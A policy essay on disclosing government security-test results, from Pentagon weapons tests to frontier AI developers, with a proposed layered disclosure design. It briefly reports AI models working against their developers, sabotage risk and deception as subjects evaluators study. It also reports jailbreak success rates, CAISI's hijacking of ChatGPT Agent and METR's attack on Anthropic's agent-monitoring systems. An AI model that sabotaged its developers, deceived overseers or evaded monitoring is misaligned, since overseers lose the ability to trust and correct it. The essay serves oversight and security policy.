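The agency had "blacklisted" critical parts of the networks at every location, which put them off limits to the testers. DOT&E writes that neither it nor the laboratory knew about the blacklist until testing began. The agency also isolated the components under test from four other sites, nine sensors and the interceptors in their silos, and supplied too little documentation for proper planning. The laboratory still found vulnerabilities, but DOT&E could not judge the security of the whole system. Inside Defense reported that the agency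 had "effectively cordoned off" important parts of the system.

The agency later began to include its blacklists in the plans for similar tests, which was more honest but still kept the testers out of the same kinds of places. DOT&E recommended that the agency stop restricting tests this way. In its wider review of missile defence that year, DOT&E also called for less restrictive tests of several other components. The following year, it still wanted more complete and realistic cyber tests of the ground-based system.

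DOT&E does not say why the agency restricted the testers. The agency may have feared a bad verdict, since DOT&E publishes verdicts on missile defence by name. It may equally have feared that testers would crash a system the country relies on to stop a nuclear missile. In either case, requiring the agency to accept testing achieved little while it could decide what the testers could attack.

DOT&E told the public about the blacklist without revealing which systems were on it. Readers could then see that the test was narrow and that its results were little evidence about the rest of the network. A tester can usually publish such limits for a private company too, because "we could not test the backup systems" helps an attacker far less than a list of those systems' flaws would.

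### Do testers censor themselves?

Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, argued in 2022 that the softening can also happen while the testers write their report. In Responsible Statecraft's *Defiant Pentagon hides poor testing results behind phony firewall*, he compared DOT&E's public accounts of the F-35 over several years. The F-35 section was 62 pages in the fiscal 2016 report, between 16 and 30 pages under the next director, and nine pages in the fiscal 2021 report. By then it no longer included tables, problems such as a gun that did not shoot where the pilot aimed, or accounts of officials manipulating test results.

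Wheeler concluded that testers were leaving out what they knew the armed services didn't want to see. He considered this worse than marking passages as CUI. Cleared readers can find restricted passages in the fuller edition, but not material the testers left out.

The leaked edition later showed that officials had withheld material from the F-35 entry, which Wheeler thought had escaped the CUI deletions because it wasn't on the published list of 22 affected programmes. Some of what he blamed on self-censorship was therefore ordinary withholding. Page counts can also fall because an office changes its format or has fewer tests to describe. But the section had already shrunk to 16 pages before the CUI edition existed, so the markings can't explain all of the decline. Someone with the leaked text could compare its F-35 entry with the one from 2016 to see how much was missing from both editions.

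Even if Wheeler is right, secrecy might not make testers franker. The services and contractors who dislike bad news also read the restricted reports and can pressure testers over them. Guertin took the opposite view, that a restricted edition let his office be more open with Congress, but neither he nor Wheeler offered a measurement.

### Whether compulsion makes confidentiality unnecessary

When a law requires a test, officials don't need to promise secrecy to get permission for it. They may still need to hide an unrepaired flaw from attackers, and the NRC gives this reason for withholding its more serious findings. Years after the flaw is repaired, that reason doesn't obviously justify hiding the mere fact that a particular plant lost an exercise.

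Testers also need help from the people who run the system, even when they have legal authority to test it. An engineer who expects the report to end a colleague's career may not tell them about an old server. A regulator can reduce that fear by naming the company in the report but not its employees.

Nobody in these cases measured how many operators would refuse a voluntary test if CISA published their names. CISA could ask the operators it tests whether they would still have agreed had they known they would be named, and ask those that decline why. If most of these operators mention outages, cost or staff time, a promise of secrecy won't persuade many more of them to take part.

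## What is disclosed today about government tests of frontier AI

"Security testing" of AI companies can mean two things, which press reports often confuse. Testers can examine a model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, to find out what it can do and what a user can trick it into doing. They can also attack the networks of the company that built it, to see whether an intruder could get in and copy the model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. CISA and the Pentagon use "red-teaming" to mean an attack on an organisation's defences, while AI companies usually use it to mean an attempt to trick a model.

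Testers can safely publish more about a model's safeguards than about the security of the company's network. If a tester finds a phrase that gets a model to explain how to make a poison, the company can change its safeguards for every user at once, and publishing the phrase afterwards does limited harm. Publishing an unrepaired weakness in the company's network could do permanent damage, because a thief could use it to steal the model's weights, which nobody can recall. The thief could then run the model on other computers and strip out its safeguards.

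There seems to be no public account of a government red team attacking the networks of a frontier AI developer (a company that builds the most capable models). The companies' own descriptions of their work with governments are about models. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, told a House of Commons committee in December that the company works with Britain's AI Security Institute on "the safety and security of our models". OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists what outsiders tested before GPT-5's release, including "offensive cybersecurity", which measures the model's ability to attack other people's systems rather than the security of OpenAI's own.

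A government may have run such a test in secret. A developer worried about foreign spies has good reason to ask for one, and neither the developer nor the government would have to announce it.

The closest public example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR says one of its staff attacked some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. Such monitoring is partly meant to catch the company's own AI agents misbehaving, so the exercise probably covered only some of the defences that an outside intruder would face. METR has also disclosed two attacks on itself in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is also an attractive target.

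### The agreements with CAISI

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does most of the publicly announced testing of models. On May 5, 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release, and the companies may provide versions with weaker safeguards or none. Testers can then measure a model's capabilities without getting past its refusals.

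CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were announced in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

Within days, the Commerce Department removed the details of the three new agreements from its website. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story, says the link first led to an error message and later to CAISI's website. Officials did not immediately respond to questions about the removal. News outlets had already reported the main points, so the deletion hid very little, but it removed the government's own statement of what it had agreed to. Outsiders know who signed and roughly what CAISI may test, but not whether a company can stop CAISI from publishing a bad result.

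CAISI has been much more open about a company that did not sign. In September 2025, it published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anyone can download and test these models without permission. The evaluation named DeepSeek's most secure model and reported that it complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. But the American government has an interest in making Chinese models look bad, so the evaluation is weak evidence that CAISI would publish similar figures about an American partner.

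### A framework that only insiders can read

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government early access to their most capable models. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose what was in it or who had seen it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

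Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. On October 30, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any records matching the narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the office refused despite a September agreement with the group.

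The office had to supply an index that describes each withheld record without revealing its contents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises it:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated July 31. Officials withheld it as classified, as protected by a cybersecurity statute, and under Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and legal advice.
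- A seven-page draft of an executive order, dated May 24, is the only record that officials cite on legal authority. They withheld it under Exemption 5 alone.
- Another 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are mostly emails telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. Officials withheld them as classified, under the cybersecurity statute, and as confidential commercial information.

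The case for withholding is strongest for the emails. Officials say they compiled the partner lists from customer lists that companies had submitted in confidence. Knowing who has early access to an unreleased model would also be useful to a thief.

The reason for withholding all seven pages of the framework is less clear. Some passages might help a developer prepare for the tests or help an adversary find gaps in them, but GAO usually handles that problem by cutting such passages. The letter says that no part of any record can reasonably be separated and released. The 2015 cybersecurity statute mainly protects threat information that companies share with the government, which does not describe the framework well, because officials wrote it themselves.

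The draft order raises a different question, because officials gave no security reason for withholding it. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, written for Protect Democracy, Allen (2026) says the government set up the process without legal authority "of any kind". That is probably too strong, since the government needs little authority to ask a company for a favour. But Allen also says the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. If he is right, the framework is not really voluntary and its legal basis matters a great deal.

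Outsiders can't tell whether government testers of frontier models have to report to anyone. By contrast, the Pentagon's weapons tester works under published rules, even when its results are secret, so anyone can look up when its annual report is due and complain if it doesn't appear.

### Flaws announced by the tester and the company

The most informative disclosure so far concerns ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025 to operate a web browser on the user's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws in it. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have combined them to take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless. CAISI's testers got past those protections by also hijacking the AI agent, and their attack worked about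 half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

OpenAI and CAISI both described this work publicly on September 12, 2025. They disclosed the product's name, the general method, the success rate and that the product had been repaired, but not the instructions for the attack. No weapons report or CISA advisory discussed so far combines all of these disclosures. Publication was fairly safe because OpenAI could repair every copy of the product at once.

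OpenAI's post also covers work by the UK institute, which tried to get ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 to help with biological weapons. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in the safeguards. OpenAI described its response only in general terms, without enough detail to match each weakness to a fix. On the same day, Anthropic published a similar account of its work with the two governments.

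All these companies could choose which findings to describe, and they had no reason to announce a flaw they had failed to fix. The 2025 disclosures are good evidence that a developer and a government tester can publish useful detail together, but we can learn little from them about what happens when the two disagree.

The UK institute set out its publication policy in February 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. It planned to publish selected results, leaving out proprietary, sensitive and national-security information, and to keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests.

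The institute has sometimes named the models it tested and sometimes not. In May 2024, it reported that five models, identified only by colours, were all highly vulnerable to basic attempts to get round their safeguards. Late that year, it and its American counterpart published joint reports on two named models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with the companies' cooperation.

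Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 went back to pooling results without names, as the Bank of England does for banks. The institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. For two models released six months apart, experts needed about 10 minutes to break the older one's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to break the newer one's. This is encouraging evidence for other developers that better safeguards are possible. But a hospital deciding which model to buy can't use the comparison, because the report doesn't identify which developer made the better one.

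### What outside evaluators may publish

Developers also let private evaluators test their models, and the publication terms of those contracts are much better known than CAISI's. OpenAI published extracts from some of its contracts in November 2025. Evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and both the contract terms and everything an unreleased model produced were confidential. Under one extract, most information stopped being confidential after two years, compared with the ten-year default for classified information, but trade secrets stayed confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and several evaluators published reports.

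METR used a procedure similar to GAO's sensitivity review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, except that the companies had volunteered. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version.

In October 2026, Anthropic offered looser terms to a METR team, which would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything itself because some of the information could help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto the conclusions of the six METR staff. It can still require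 them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Anthropic used that power heavily within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore could not check the conclusions, much like readers of DOT&E's annual report. But METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so its readers knew what was missing, unlike many readers of the Pentagon's fiscal 2021 weapons report.

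Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Swire treated the security and competitive effects of disclosure separately, but they are very hard to distinguish here, because faster rivals might well make AI more dangerous and would also take customers from Anthropic.

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked about the redactions. A week later, White replied that Anthropic would not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify and called it "a trade-off". When the Pentagon blocked GAO's F-35 report, Congress's defence committees still received the full text. Byrne's committee received only the public version, but it may have had little power to insist on more because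 Anthropic is an American company.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of how a public version can mislead without being false. Anthropic reported publicly in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it also called a figure above two plausible. Only someone who had read both versions could have noticed the difference. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

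Evaluators who see the full text can also review the redactions. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the published reasons. A judge can do something similar for a government record, but only if a requester sues.

OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving four organisations, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models work against their developers. METR is examining OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and Transluce is checking the company's own tests for problems such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. None is testing whether an intruder could steal the weights.

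Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out some of the conditions. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes more of Apollo's.

| Arrangement | What the company can keep out | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts of 2025 | anything it does not approve in writing | very little, since the terms were confidential |
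| METR at Anthropic | non-public information, but the company has no veto over the report | that redactions exist, and whether findings depend on them |
| Transluce at OpenAI | non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether the limits affected the conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; what staff say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | how redactions and refusals to confirm limit the conclusions |

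OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models may matter more than its redactions. A developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and Transluce won't be able to publish any problem it finds during that time. Transluce can give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee could press the company to act, but Transluce's terms don't provide for sending the complete findings to any government body.

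OpenAI can also ask for a delay before publication. A delay is easy to justify while the company repairs a flaw, but harder for a finding about how it trains its models, because nobody can exploit such a finding in the same way.

Critics have focused on access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Mowshowitz agreed, though he was glad that OpenAI had started the pilot voluntarily. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its six weeks at OpenAI began only in early December, and Apollo's team will stay four months, so nobody yet knows how OpenAI will treat a damaging finding.

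### Redaction rules in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain how far outside evaluators took part.

A developer may redact these documents to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. METR voluntarily did something similar in its November report. The developer still decides what to remove, although the state's attorney general can sue over violations.

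The law requires developers to describe how they protect their model weights, but not to publish the results of any tests of that protection. California's emergency services office receives reports of serious incidents, and these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed that June required developers to publish their safety protocols "with appropriate redactions", and let state officials see them with only the redactions that federal law required. Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, which the amended act broadly follows.

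The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it send their safety frameworks and reports on their models to the EU's AI Office. They publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce serious risks, and can leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The code also treats red-teaming of a company's own networks as one way to check its security. European officials could therefore learn how a developer did in such a test without the public knowing it took place.

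Congress has not passed a comparable law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027. The bill would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which would offer "standardized and classified testing". Each company would receive a formal report on its results. If officials classified that report, only people with clearances could read it, and the engineers who would have to fix the flaws might not have clearances.

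## Which disclosure model would suit security tests of AI developers

Suppose a government red team tries to steal the weights of an unreleased model from the company that trained it. Officials would have to decide beforehand what to tell the public about the result. They could publish a verdict that names the company, an anonymized account of how the attack worked, or totals that pool results from several companies. They could also restrict the whole report to the government and Congress.

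### Proposals so far

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) come closest to a full design in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They sketch a hypothetical law that would turn CAISI into a regulator of companies developing high-risk models. Red teams from the National Security Agency or CISA would attack some of these companies' systems and report to the regulator. A company that failed might get 30 days to fix a critical flaw and 90 days for a moderate one. If it missed the deadline, the regulator could fine it or halt its training runs.

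Their proposals use three of the four models. The regulator would publish yearly totals "aggregated without lab identifiers". It could also publish an annual list of companies that broke the rules and what each had done about the violation. In a separate chapter on voluntary cooperation, they suggest publishing anonymized red-team findings if the company consents. A company that failed a test but made repairs on time would probably stay anonymous. This would pressure companies to make repairs, which is where the Pentagon's record is weakest, but the public might never hear of a company that failed every year and fixed the flaws each time.

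The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would identify companies from the start. It would rely on licensed private evaluators rather than government red teams. At least every six months, they would assess how well the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, control catastrophic risks. These developers' safety frameworks would have to cover the protection of model weights. Within 30 days of receiving a report, the company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. Somewhat smaller developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that this audit does not test whether the framework is adequate. LegiScan listed the bill as pending in a House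 committee in September.

Anthropic's rival draft bill, leaked in October, would let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, quotes a lawyer who predicts that these evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A government red team has less reason to be lenient, because it doesn't need the company's next contract. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security.

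*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the full audit report to the company's board and, in some cases, its regulators. Other government bodies could get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a standard summary of the scope, the conclusions and how much confidence they deserve. The company could publish a longer summary if the auditor attested that it was fair. The FRONTIER Act has no such check on the summary.

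Nobody seems to have proposed keeping all results of such tests secret. Congress has ordered the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft by foreign states, and AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) notes that the agency may issue it in classified or unclassified form. The law does not cover test results. The government's new tests of models come closer to the restricted approach. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports that an official would not say how the results would be disclosed.

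There also seems to be no published proposal for a government red team to issue a named verdict on every AI developer it tests. That option is included below by analogy with DOT&E, which issues such verdicts on weapons.

### How well can one company in five hide?

An anonymized report hides a company only among the others that readers think it could be. The information needed to identify the company can be measured in bits, where one bit rules out half the candidates. Identifying one of n equally likely candidates takes log₂(n) bits, which is 6.6 bits for about 100 civilian agencies but only 2.3 bits for five frontier developers.

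A detail that is true of a fraction f of the candidates gives the reader log₂(1/f) bits of information. Suppose a report mentions that an agency has its own red team, which is true of one agency in four, and answers to a parent organisation, which is true of half. If the two details are independent, they give the reader 3 bits and narrow the 100 agencies to about 12. Now suppose a report on an AI developer mentions that it rents its data centres, which is true of three of the five developers, and was about to release a model, which is true of only one of those three. These details give the reader 0.7 and 1.6 bits, which together are enough to identify the developer.

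The fractions are invented, but real readers would often start with some information about which company is the careless one. If they think one company is 60 percent likely to be it and each of the other four is 10 percent likely, only 1.8 bits of uncertainty remain. A rival's employee who knows that the report isn't about their own company starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

To leave at least three candidates, CISA would have to cut every detail or combination of details that fewer than three of the five companies share. It could keep lessons about unread alerts and old accounts, which its existing advisories already cover, but it would probably lose the details other AI developers need most, those about how a company stores its weights. CISA could instead publish the finding in a report covering 50 technology companies, which would raise the protection to 5.6 bits but make it harder to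 say anything specific to AI. Mitch and colleagues cite a precedent, a 2023 advisory in which the National Security Agency and CISA described common faults from many tests of large organisations.

Publishing only totals can also reveal individual companies' results when few companies are tested. If five companies were tested and red teams reached the model weights at all five, the total would show that every company had failed. The group could be this small under the RAND proposal, in which only the highest of three risk tiers includes government penetration testing among its example requirements. Pooling three years of tests would make individual results harder to identify, but some would be old by the time they were published.

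### One finding, published four ways

Larkspur is an invented AI developer. A red team took over the account of a contractor who had left the company and used it to reach a server that builds Larkspur's software. The server could read the storage system that holds the company's model weights. Over nine days, the team copied out a dummy file the same size as the weights. An alarm went off on the second day, but an engineer assumed the traffic was a backup. Larkspur closed the account the day it learned of the attack, but needs five months to cut the server off from the storage system.

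| Model | What the public would read |
|---|---|
| Named verdict | "Larkspur did not withstand a team imitating an organised criminal group. The team could have taken the model weights. Repairs are incomplete." |
| Anonymized findings | "At one AI developer, a former contractor's account led to a build server that could read model weights. Staff mistook an alarm for a backup. Developers should delete old accounts, keep build servers away from weights and limit how much data can leave weight storage." |
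| Pooled totals | "Red teams tested five developers. They reached weight storage at three, and at two of those they went unnoticed for more than a week." |
| Government and Congress only | Nothing, or the title of a classified report. |

Nobody has measured how these models would work for AI developers, so the ratings below are judgements based on the tests of weapons, agencies, nuclear plants and banks.

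| | Named verdict | Anonymized findings | Pooled totals | Government and Congress only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help to attackers | some, by showing whom to try first | a lot before the repair, little afterwards | very little, unless nearly every company failed | none, unless the report leaks |
| Pressure to repair | fairly strong | weak, unless readers guess the name | weak on any one company | depends on the regulator and committees |
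| Use to other defenders | little | high | some, for setting priorities | little, unless officials brief them |
| Developers' willingness | lowest | fairly high, until a report gives somebody away | high | highest |
| Public check on the company | partial | almost none | almost none | none |
| Public check on the tester | weak | better, since readers can judge the method | weak | none |

Publicity might put less pressure on an AI company than one would expect. Mitch and colleagues describe a US government website, nicknamed the "wall of shame", that lists breaches of health data affecting more than 500 people. They think such lists work best where customers or courts can punish the company. But a hospital that buys an AI service cares mainly about its patients' records, and theft of the model's weights would mostly harm other people. Much of the pressure from a published test result that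 named the company would therefore have to come from regulators, government buyers and the company's own staff.

The benefit to other defenders also differs from the civilian case. By Swire's reasoning, publication does the most good when nobody can warn the defenders privately, but an official could telephone all five frontier developers in an afternoon. A private warning to those five would miss smaller developers, cloud companies and evaluators that hold secrets for several developers.

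Secrecy may also do less than its supporters expect to make companies willing to be tested. Mitch and colleagues suggest that developers may hesitate to let in government red teams because of their intellectual property, their duties to protect personal data, the risk of disruption, and the government scrutiny that a discovered flaw could bring. Keeping the report from the public doesn't reassure a company worried about its regulator. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with an open exercise in which the testers and the company's defenders work side by side, after agreeing on how to share the findings.

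### A layered design

The four models conflict less than they seem because they release different parts of a finding and can do so at different times. The design below combines the practices of DOT&E, CISA and GAO with some features of the AI proposals. Nobody appears to have proposed the whole combination for AI developers.

1. Thirty days after the company receives the test report, the regulator publishes a named verdict. It gives the dates of the test, the kind of attacker the team imitated, whether the team could have taken the weights, and whether the company put any systems off limits.
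2. Once testers have confirmed the repair, the regulator publishes the method in enough detail for other defenders to use.
3. Cleared staff of designated committees receive the full report on the same day as the company.
4. Every publication states how many findings the regulator is withholding, and for what reasons.

Larkspur's verdict would come out a month after the report, and the account of the contractor's login would follow about four months later. The regulator might add that it was withholding 7 of 11 findings, 5 because repairs were under way and 2 to protect trade secrets. The Pentagon's public report for fiscal 2021 had no reliable count of this kind.

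The regulator could give its verdict as one of the five security levels that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can keep out amateurs, and one at level 3 can handle criminal syndicates or disloyal employees. At level 5, it could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND wrote the levels as targets for defenders, but using them as public grades would be new.

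The scale is coarse enough that a published grade reveals little to attackers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, Irregular's summary of the RAND report its chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways to attack, and "failed at level 3" does not reveal which of them worked. Testers should not award the top grades, though. DOT&E wrote in 2019 that none of the military's red teams could routinely imitate an advanced state, so a team's failure to break in would be poor evidence that a developer had reached level 5.

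Some attack methods would have to stay secret even after the company fixed the flaws they exposed. Government testers can imitate techniques known only from classified intelligence, and publishing one could show a foreign intelligence service that the United States had discovered it. The company's engineers would still need a version of the findings they could read without clearances. The public count should list these findings separately, because officials could otherwise use the exception to withhold findings that are merely embarrassing.

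A verdict also needs to expire. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change, which can happen within weeks at an AI company. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator who decides that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid must report this to the government and the company within seven days. A similar rule for security tests would stop Larkspur from advertising a good grade after moving its weights to an untested data centre.

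### Who rules on redactions

The FRONTIER Act lets the company make the first redactions, where "reasonably necessary" to protect trade secrets, security and a few other interests. The company must describe and justify what it removed. If a new Under Secretary of Commerce, the US Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must rule on it within 30 days and may read the full text.

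That is quick, but it leaves out the evaluator, who knows best whether a redaction has distorted the findings. Members of the public can't start the process either, and the bill exempts assessment reports held by the Under Secretary from the Freedom of Information Act, so the company's redactions stand unless an official objects.

Brundage and colleagues would send disputes to arbitration or to a body that sets auditing standards. For a government red team, the arbiter should be independent of the testers as well as the company, because the testers may want to hide a botched test as much as the company wants to hide a breach. The Federation of American Scientists describes a similar conflict in the government's framework for testing models, which lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the standards and decide which models meet them.

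The five-member, Senate-confirmed board in the RAND proposal is one candidate to rule on redactions. Mitch and colleagues would already have it oversee major enforcement and policy decisions, so this would be a modest addition. The testers, the company and the committees should be able to appeal to it. GAO could examine a sample of the rulings each year and publish how often it disagreed with them.

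### When a repair will take months or years

A developer can close an account within thirty days, but it can't rebuild a data centre in that time. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach level 5, the top level, which suggests that no company could reach it by patching its software. A finding that a developer falls short of level 5 is therefore safe to publish, because foreign states would learn very little from it that they couldn't guess.

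Failing verdicts are more dangerous to publish at the lower levels. If Larkspur fails against ordinary criminals, thousands of possible attackers will learn from the published result that they have a chance, whereas only a few states could exploit a failure at level 5. The case for delay is therefore strongest for the worst results, even though the public has the most reason to want them.

A delay can reveal the result. If the regulator has published verdicts on four of five companies and everyone knows that the fifth test is over, readers will guess why that verdict is late. The regulator can reduce this risk by not announcing when tests begin or end, so that a three-month delay looks like a test that started late. If every company is due a verdict by the end of the year, this works only until then, so the regulator should publish any delayed verdict at that point and keep only the method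 secret.

Larkspur could also protect its weights during the five months by moving them to an isolated system or no longer using the build server, though this would slow its research. In the RAND proposal, the regulator could halt training or deployment until the company resolved a critical problem. Before recommending a longer delay, testers should therefore ask whether the company can quickly contain a flaw it cannot yet fix.

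### Verdicts that move share prices

Several frontier developers are part of publicly traded companies, and a failed test could move the share price. Testers, officials and committee staff would know the result at least a month before investors. US insider-trading law covers members of Congress and their staff, but sharing a report makes it harder to find out who traded on it or passed it on. The regulator should keep a list of everyone who reads the report, ban them from trading in the company's shares, and publish the verdict after the market closes.

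The company should be free to disclose its own verdict at any time, as long as it leaves out the method. Otherwise it might have to choose between following the government's testing rules and meeting its duties to shareholders. This matters for private companies too. Larkspur might be raising money during those 30 days, and its new investors would reasonably want to know that the red team could have stolen its main asset.

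### Would a bad verdict invite a thief?

A state that wants to steal an American model already knows which few companies to attack. If exactly one of five companies is weak and the state tries them in random order, it will find the weak one on the third attempt on average, so publishing that company's name would save it two attempts. If exactly one of the 173 weapons programmes on DOT&E's oversight list were weak, the same search would take 87 attempts on average, and publishing the programme's name would save 86. A state with enough hackers to attack all five companies at once would not need the published result to find the weak one.

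The verdict is more useful to a state planning attacks that it can't easily repeat. Recruiting an employee may take years, and a rare software flaw may stop working once a defender notices it, so a spy agency would prefer to use such methods on the company with the weakest defences. Nobody can take back stolen weights, so even a small increase in the risk of theft should count.

Publication is still worth the risk if it shortens the repair time enough. If naming the company multiplies the monthly risk of theft by m and cuts the repair time from T₀ to T₁ months, total exposure falls when m × T₁ is less than T₀. For example, if naming raises the monthly risk by half, a six-month repair has to shrink to less than four months. Nobody has measured m or the effect on repair times for AI developers. But much of the benefit could come before publication, because a company that knows the date has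 a reason to finish the repair by then. If it does, attackers learn of the failure too late to use that flaw.

### Objections from the three positions

People who favour DOT&E's model could object that a company may ignore a bad grade for years, much as the F-35 programme's cyber deficiencies have persisted through several annual reports. A grade alone may well not be enough, so the layered design would also need the repair deadlines and penalties of the RAND proposal, and the regulator would have to update the verdict when a deadline passed. Congress would have to give the regulator those powers, which no government tester of AI companies now has.

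They might also complain that outsiders can't check the tester. Publishing the scope and restrictions helps, because readers can see if a company kept the testers away from its newest data centre. Brundage and colleagues suggest having a second auditor repeat some audits with the same access. A second red team could repeat the test at one company a year. The two teams would not find the same flaws, but if one reached the model weights in a week and the other rated the company secure, the regulator would need to explain the difference.

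CISA's officials could object that naming companies will make them less frank. They are probably right about the early tests, so a first round without verdicts, like the joint exercise that Mitch and colleagues suggest, would be a sensible concession. It should have an announced end date. After that, anonymity would do little to protect a company that readers can identify from two details. The government also has other ways to secure cooperation. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that federal contracts, research money and export controls give officials considerable leverage over companies in nominally voluntary model tests. An article in Lawfare adds that companies want to avoid headlines about bypassing federal testing. Both points should also apply to tests of a company's own security.

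Auditors object that there may not yet be a consistent way to grade companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that a proposed federal framework for AI depends on evaluation methods that do not yet exist. Mitch and colleagues found a similar gap in security when they compared 126 of RAND's recommended measures with existing standards. Several important measures, including simulated attempts to steal model weights, had no explicit standard. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn RAND's top security level into requirements, has begun to fill this gap.

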